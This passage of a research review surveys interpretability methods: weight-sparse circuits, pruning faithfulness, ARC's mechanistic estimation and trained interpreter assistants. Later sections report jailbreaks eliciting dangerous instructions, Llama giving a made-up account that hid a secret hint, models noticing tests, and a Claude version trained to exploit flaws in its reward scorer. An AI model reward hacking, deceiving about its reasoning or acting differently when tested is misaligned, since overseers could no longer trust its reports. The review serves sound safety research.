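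The opening mark is a single token, a round bracket joined to either a double or a single quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron detects that a string has opened because it is positive for both kinds of mark. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark rather than the words inside the string, and copies the value from there. The model then predicts a double closing mark if the value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

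The entire circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task. The researchers still think 41 is few enough that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. They spent roughly a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

The circuit for nested lists is messier but gives better evidence that the researchers understand it. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average passes a threshold. An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. It did, as did dense models of similar ability. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it. Google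 DeepMind's team wants explanatory projects to produce falsifiable predictions of this kind. But the main components of this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### The comparison with 2022

Gao measures the field's progress against a well-known circuit that researchers described in 2022. They used it to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total, and the researchers did not try to explain the layers between the heads. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the sparse models handle behaviours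 of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

Gao's test of the circuit is also slightly stricter. The 2022 researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over prompts for the same task. Those averages still contain information the prompts share, such as that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it. Gao uses averages over all the training text, which removes most of that information.

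In a footnote, Gao concedes that his team built new models to be interpretable, while the 2022 researchers explained one that already existed. He guesses that his methods can be extended to existing models and thinks the comparison is still informative. But the caveat deserves more prominence, because the drop from 1,500 channels to six reflects a different model, a different task and finer-grained parts. The 16-fold figure is a fairer measure of what sparsity contributes, because it compares circuits for the same tasks in models that predict text about equally well.

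### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. Better software could narrow the gap but not close it, because AI chips get their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are too scattered to form such blocks.

Sparsity also makes models less capable. When a model's total size is fixed, zeroing out more of its weights makes its circuits smaller but its text predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable.

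The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Gao's announcement of the paper by asking how the method could find circuits for something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. The paper acknowledges that, even on optimistic assumptions, circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be enormous, and people might need AI to understand them. It also says that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

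Gao does not expect anyone to train frontier models this way. In the announcement, he said he hopes to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

### Do the pruned circuits match the model?

The strongest challenge came in February 2026 with *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, by Jacob Drori, who was working in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result. On two of his three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four ways in which they did not match what the full model was doing.

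Drori first tested pruning on a nonsense task. In the normal task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she", and uses "he" after a male name. Drori changed the targets to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The normal task needed about 10 nodes, so the method favours real behaviour to some extent.

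In the circuit for the sensible version, the attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, but in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name. Individual nodes also changed roles. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but its activation in the full model did not predict whether a sentence was a question.

Drori's last test used a simplified form of the 2022 task, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. To tell the two rules apart, Drori used prompts with two names of the same gender. The full model got 81% of these right, so it must mostly have used the correct rule. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 reached the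 target error, but many of the resulting circuits followed the wrong rule.

Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning removes most of the signal, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can produce an effect that originally took many. When Drori held the scale at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another, so layer normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

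Gao and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, but argued that setting discarded nodes to their average values was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should do more harm than good. That is reasonable for nodes picked at random, but pruning searches a huge number of combinations for one that lowers the error, so it will find the unusual cases where the disturbance helps. A researcher who had seen similar results with another method explained in the comments that the search can pick removals whose effects cancel out. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch back on, since a faithful circuit should keep working whatever the adversary picks.

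Drori replaced discarded nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao's team at OpenAI used averages. A commenter who seems to have worked on the original project was surprised, writing that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite", but called the evidence about changed roles "very crisp". Drori said in hindsight that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though matching a pronoun to a name would have taken about 100 nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders had already found, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate, including the choice of replacement value.

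Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. But the 16-fold figure depends on pruning, so someone needs to measure it again with a method that finds faithful circuits. The prediction about long lists is better supported, because Gao's team confirmed it on the unpruned model.

### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided this problem by ablating one weight at a time, which leaves no combination to search for. They also dropped the focus on chosen tasks and asked whether a short description could predict when a weight matters anywhere in text like the model's training data.

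They set one weight to zero, ran the model over a body of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule *f*, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this undid:

recovery(*f*) = 1 − (*E*_f − *E*₀) / (*E*_off − *E*₀)

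Here *E*₀ is the intact model's prediction error, *E*_off is the error with the weight removed everywhere, and *E*_f is the error with it restored where the rule applies. A rule counted as good if restoring the weight where it applied undid at least 75% of the added error, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. Rules that applied to more than half of the text did not count. In the strictest version of the test, a rule also had to hold across ten fresh samples of text.

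By that standard, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled in OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable, as were 9.6% of those in Drori's. The figures for dense models were 1.5% for Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small public model. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which does not match its table of results. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models met the standard.

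The gap between sparse and dense models is good evidence that sparse training does something useful, regardless of any problems with the pruning. The absolute numbers are less reliable, since they varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking stayed the same. The rules also cover only a few neighbouring tokens, so a weight with a clear but more abstract role would fail. Even a weight that passes is only partly understood, because the rule describes when the weight matters but not what it computes. A score of 15% on a small model of Python code is still low for a programme that aims at full understanding.

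### Circuits in models that already exist

Gao's team made a first attempt to apply its method to dense models through "bridges". A bridge is a pair of simple maps that translate a dense model's activations into a sparse model's and back. The team placed one before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. It trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction as the dense model alone.

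They tested this with two small edits. In a four-layer sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single" and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model, whose probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridges can therefore carry a feature from one model to the other. This is only weak evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit, because a steering vector made from two contrasting prompts could have much the same effect. The team suggests bridging a sparse model to a larger one on a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception, which would take less work than explaining everything.

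Removing weights from a model after training takes less compute than training a sparse model, but it doesn't seem to simplify the computation. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy and extracted circuits for 100 kinds of image. Circuits in the dense model used 15.0% of the nodes on average, and those in the main set of pruned models used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Zhang guarded against the normalisation problem and compared circuits that matched their models equally well. The result does not contradict OpenAI's, because a model with 10% of its weights left is 100 times as dense as OpenAI's sparsest and learned its task before it was pruned.

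Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had more success by rewriting the weights. They approximate each dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each unit between *A* and *B* reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can ablate it like a feature. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small and then adjusted the nonzero values. The rewritten model predicted text as well as a sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of weights (an error of 3.44 against 3.45), and needed less than 1% of the training text. Its circuits worked on all four test tasks, while the sparse-trained model's failed on two, including the indirect-object task. But the sparse-trained model was only about 68% sparse, so the comparison doesn't fairly test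 OpenAI's recipe. Another limitation is that the circuits explain the rewritten model, which only approximates GPT-2.

Parameter decomposition starts from the same intuition. It splits a trained model's weights into a sum of simple components, trained so that only a few matter for any given input. Newer versions ablate the supposedly unneeded components in combinations chosen by an adversary, which addresses the weakness that Drori found in pruning. It is difficult to make the components reproduce the original model closely enough. When Yan and colleagues tried a recent version on one matrix of GPT-2, the match was too poor to include in their comparison of circuits, and they had to use a variant.

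Anthropic's circuit tracing already works on large production models. Researchers replace the model's layers of neurons with transcoders, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer on a single prompt, and draw the result as a graph. Gao counts this as ambitious work, and Google DeepMind accepts it as a standard tool where transcoders are available, so the two camps have little reason to argue about it.

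Gao and colleagues point out that circuit tracing does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. It also needs a new graph for each prompt, because the connections that hold across all prompts are noisy. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives an example from a small transformer, where the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" pushes the model to predict "utions" next, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection only makes predictions worse and is probably a by-product of packing many features into too few dimensions, so it would be a mistake to read it as part of the model's reasoning.

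The transcoders introduce errors too. In Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best replacement model for GPT-2 Small reached a token accuracy of 59%. Georg Lange, who has argued that cross-layer transcoders can give unfaithful circuits, found that they failed on memorised sequences, which should have been the easiest cases. Drori expects transcoder graphs to be more faithful than his pruned circuits, because their parts aren't selected directly for task performance, but he would like someone to check.

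### Choosing between features and circuits

An SAE describes what a model represents at one point, while a circuit describes how one step produces the next. An SAE trained on the first layer of the quotation-mark model might well find a feature for double marks, but it would not show that an attention head copies this feature to the end of the string. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explains this distinction in terms of sparsity. SAEs make each feature active only occasionally, but they don't limit how many other features it connects to. Training with sparse weights does limit this. Gao considers having to train a new model a drawback, but he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

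Labels for activations can also hide detail. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in OpenAI's sparse model that responds to numbers. They found that its nine incoming weights have separate roles, with some mattering for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. An SAE researcher might label the neuron "digits" and miss these differences.

| Approach | Main cost | Question it suits |
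|---|---|---|
| SAE | Training a second network, which loses some of the model's information | What does this model represent that nobody thought to look for? |
| Circuit tracing | Transcoders for every layer, and a separate graph for each prompt | Why did this model give this answer? |
| Weight-sparse training | A new model at 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Can people understand every step of a small model's computation? |
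| Parameter decomposition | A difficult optimisation that may not match the model closely | Which parts of an existing model's weights work together? |
| Sparse factorisation | Approximation errors that build up across layers | Can researchers find compact circuits without training a new model? |

A researcher who already knows which concept to detect needs none of these methods, since a linear probe takes fewer resources and usually does better. Circuit tracing is best for investigating a strange answer from a deployed model, provided the researcher confirms the graph by intervening on the original model. Weight-sparse models suit people who want to find out whether Gao's programme can work. After Drori's results, a pruning method that holds up under adversarial testing would help them more than another, smaller circuit.

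Circuit researchers may also come to depend less on SAEs and transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's, and traces circuits directly through those neurons. If this holds up on frontier models, researchers could trace their circuits without training an SAE or transcoder, and would no longer have to wonder whether a circuit belongs to the model or to the trained substitute.

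## Two other ways to measure understanding: tiny test models and trained AI assistants

Leo Gao scores an explanation by how faithfully it reproduces a network's behaviour, while Google DeepMind's team judges it by its results on a proxy task. Two responses to the debate propose other measures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory nonprofit, asks whether an explanation lets someone deduce how accurate a model is. Jacob Steinhardt, of the research organisation Transluce, wants to train an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. Neither proposal requires a person to hold the whole explanation in their head, which one of Gao's commenters thought nobody could do.

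### Predicting accuracy without running the model

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of small networks trained to do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. ARC offers them as test cases for any ambitious interpretability programme, and thinks researchers will need to be able to understand networks with a few hundred parameters easily before they can fully understand one with billions. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

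For ARC, explaining a model means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, deduced from the weights without running the model on sampled inputs. A researcher who knows only that a model must choose between ten positions can make a crude mechanistic estimate of 10%. Even that estimate gets a score, so researchers can tell whether their next attempt is better. They can't yet do this with Gao's strictest measures.

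ARC judges estimates in two ways. The more practical one is to compare them with random sampling, which means running the model on *N* random inputs and counting how often it is right. If the true accuracy is *p*, the average squared error of sampling is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

A good mechanistic estimate should have an error at least as small for the same amount of computing.

The stricter test is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits, with one bit for correctly calling a coin toss. Researchers add up the surprise in everything they had to check about the weights, then add any surprise that remains in the model's accuracy given the explanation. ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total is no larger than the bits of optimisation used to select it, which is roughly how far training narrowed down the possible weights. A long list of unexplained coincidences fails this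 test because each one adds to the total.

### Ten parameters and forty bits

ARC's smallest worked example is a network with ten parameters that reads two numbers, *x*₀ and then *x*₁. Its task is to pick out the second-largest number, which here is the smaller of the two. The network updates its two neurons after each number, then gives each position a score. Let Δ be the score for *x*₁ minus the score for *x*₀. The network is right if Δ is positive when *x*₁ is smaller and negative when *x*₀ is smaller.

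Each neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Δ therefore follows a simple formula within each of six wedges of the plane of possible inputs:

Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

Both coefficients are positive, but their values differ from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges, the network is always right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. The other two contain the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, where the right answer changes, so there the coefficients should be equal. In the trained network they match to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore very slightly tilted, and the network is wrong only about inputs that fall between that line and the true one. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is about

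1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. ARC reached it with a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

The total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of all ten parameters and whether each of the four weights between the neurons was larger or smaller than 1, which added 14 bits. Checking which coefficient was larger in four wedges added another 4. The near-equality in the remaining two wedges added 11 bits each, or 22 in total. The form of Δ added nothing, since it follows from the signs and sizes already checked.

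ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation that selected the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It did not measure the optimisation separately. The number of bits in the weights sets an upper limit, but ten ordinary 32-bit weights would contain 320 bits, so the verdict of full understanding is partly a judgement call. ARC could also use the explanation to build a perfect version by hand, with every weight set to +1 or −1, which supports that verdict. In that version, the score for the first position is *x*₁ − *x*₀ and the score for the second is *x*₀ − *x*₁, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

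### Stuck at 432 parameters

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Even at this size, it has too many regions for ARC to count checking each one as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. Their estimates were about as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less understand this network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

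The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so ARC looked for features instead. Neurons 2 and 4 are almost disconnected from the others. Neuron 2 holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest one raised the maximum. Three more neurons use these values to compute what the maximum would be without one of the recent numbers. This helps find the second-largest number, which is the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC extended the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

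The analysis then stalled. Most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected. The trained network has too few neurons to be a copy of the hand-built one, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how the errors build up in the more complicated neurons. ARC can therefore describe part of the network but can't deduce its 95.3% accuracy from its weights. Sampling is hard to beat for a network this small. Ten thousand random sequences give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and running them takes around 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

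ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network. A method could get one number right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the error over many altered versions. Two readers soon made partial progress. One closely fitted the signals reaching four of the neurons with a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest had appeared. The other, Martin Keane, found that the network became 100% accurate when he set every input except the largest two to zero, and that it encodes the answer differently depending on which of those two comes first. ARC's side asked whether he could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights rather than observing them. No solution seems to have been published by early December 2026.

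The neurons that ARC could read are the ones with few strong connections, which fits Gao's reasons for training weight-sparse transformers. The hand-built network, which does the task in a tidy way with 22 neurons, also raises a doubt about ARC's claim that understanding these models is practically a prerequisite for understanding language models. A language model has far more neurons, so it might do the task in a way that is easier to understand than 16 neurons that have to share the work.

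### ARC's plans for trained networks

ARC treats this kind of analysis as a warm-up for finding an algorithm that produces mechanistic estimates automatically. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. ARC ultimately wants to estimate the probability that a model does something catastrophic. Taking *N* samples is almost useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than 1 in *N*, and a capable model might recognise the tests. With a good estimate, developers could train the model to lower that probability even if they had never seen it misbehave.

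The first success, described in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, was a method for simple, untrained layered networks with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate some probabilities 100 times too low for sampling to detect with similar computation, in some cases to within 30%.

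Training adds structure that this method ignores. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which structure to track, and to update the advice at each step of training. This part of the plan is much less developed. A researcher giving a personal view of ARC's work admits that the organisation doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

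Even random networks can be difficult to analyze. In 2026, ARC ran a public contest to estimate their average outputs on a fixed computing budget. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and sampling methods led. The entrant jamesrahenry reported one team's calculation that even a perfect version of the standard formula-based approach would have finished about fifth. His tests suggest that formulas do better on wider and shallower networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used such networks, 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closed on 17 October.

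Paul Christiano returned in 2026 to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that finding an explanation of a trained network is not much harder than finding the network itself, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He regards ambitious mechanistic interpretability as a similar bet with worse odds. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. The 432-parameter network is some evidence against the plan's assumption, because training found it easily and nobody has explained it. This evidence is limited because people did most of the work of trying to explain it by hand, while Christiano is betting on an automated search.

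### Training an assistant to do the interpreting

Steinhardt set out his alternative in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* in December 2025. He thinks pragmatists are right to test their work against real behaviour but give too little weight to how networks build complicated computations from simpler ones. Ambitious researchers take this seriously, but he finds their approach "very indirect and potentially impossible".

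He proposes choosing a task that an AI could do well only if it had learned something important about a network's internals, such as predicting what happens when someone intervenes on them. Researchers would train an assistant on many examples of this task and design it so that people can extract what it has learned. More data and computing should then improve interpretability, as they do for other AI abilities.

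Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built an assistant of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. It has two parts. The encoder reads an activation *a* from one of Llama's middle layers, scores it against 32,768 learned concepts and keeps only the 16 highest scores. It then turns those back into a vector:

*a*′ = *W*_emb TopK(*W*_enc *a* + *b*)

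Here *W*_enc and *b* produce the scores, TopK sets all but the highest to zero, and *W*_emb builds the new vector. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives *a*′ and a question in plain English, such as whether the model is using a shortcut, and writes an answer. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, its list of concepts has to be useful for many different questions. The decoder gets information about Llama's internals only through this list, since it doesn't receive the original activation.

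Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on 72 million tokens of web text. They cut passages into three pieces of 16 tokens and gave Llama the first two. The encoder passed on concepts from the second piece, and the decoder used them to predict the third. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as their marital status. A separate automated system wrote a description of each concept from the text that activated it most.

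The researchers compared the assistant with simply asking Llama, and with LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads the activations directly, with no list of concepts in between. One test used three kinds of jailbreak that got Llama to give dangerous instructions. When the jailbreak presented the instructions as part of a dream, the assistant identified what Llama was about to do in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for every other method. In another test, the researchers asked Llama for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had got the answer, Llama tended to give a made-up mathematical explanation. The assistant and LatentQA were much better at revealing the hint.

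The list of concepts is supposed to make the assistant readable, but it sometimes makes the assistant perform worse. On the most complicated jailbreak, the assistant did more than three times as well when the researchers removed the list and gave the decoder the full activations. This version was also the best at revealing the secret hint. More training narrowed the gap on some tasks, but the encoder's concepts stopped becoming much more interpretable at around 100 million tokens. That is an early limit for a method whose main attraction is that it should scale. With more training data, SAEs that kept 50 features active overtook the encoder in interpretability. SAEs also did better when the researchers planted a concept in Llama's activations and looked for features whose descriptions matched it.

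### Answers that nobody can check

Steinhardt says the assistant has an incentive to understand the model completely, and presumably would with enough data and a large enough network. Even if he is right, only the assistant would understand the model. People would be relying on another network they can't read, and would have to trust its answers in exactly the cases where they can't check them. An assistant that has been right about thousands of ordinary activations could still be wrong about the first one in which a model is scheming. ARC's researchers avoid this kind of trust. Their sense of "mechanistic" rules out assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, both for the whole model and for each of its components.

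The list of concepts is meant to help with this by letting a person look up what the decoder was given. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited concern for the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues call this independent evidence, but it is weak because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, and the question invited an answer about self-interest.

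A second example is more convincing because the explanation has causal support from outside the assistant. Llama sometimes answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such comparisons, and date-related concepts were active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error.

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) do away with the list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary prose and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If *z* is the description of an activation *h*, and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt version, training minimises

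‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The descriptions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude and by penalising large departures from the original writing style.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* uses NLAs as its main example of work that could fail both as science and as safety research. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, so the method doesn't explain the mechanism. A description might also include a thought about being tested when the activation contained nothing of the kind. The post takes both points from the limitations in Anthropic's paper, and its summary is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the method black-box and non-mechanistic, and name invented structure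 as the most worrying possibility.

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make these less common. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several tokens. The researchers could check claims about the text, but they had no comparable way to check claims about the model's thinking, which are the post's concern.

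The researchers did find indirect evidence that the descriptions reflect something real. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description said so. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference as a steering vector. Claude changed its rhyme to fit about half the time. Making a test more realistic also reduced how often descriptions mentioned being tested, or at least didn't increase it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such mentions at a rate of 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% in ordinary conversations. The method also misses things. On a blackmail test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention this.

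The post's prediction about safety looks too pessimistic so far. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, then had an AI auditor investigate it. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified this hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools, including SAEs. The NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it might have been recalling the planted documents rather than reading the activation. But memory alone doesn't explain why NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but never the underlying motive. Simple methods also worked well. When the auditor could search the documents used in the first stage of training, it usually found the answer quickly without an NLA.

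Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA descriptions showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. This led the researchers to search for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found some. Because they test the hypotheses separately, an invented description wastes some time but doesn't become a finding. The researchers accept that a linear probe might also work for detecting test awareness, and it would need far less compute than an NLA, which writes hundreds of tokens about every activation.
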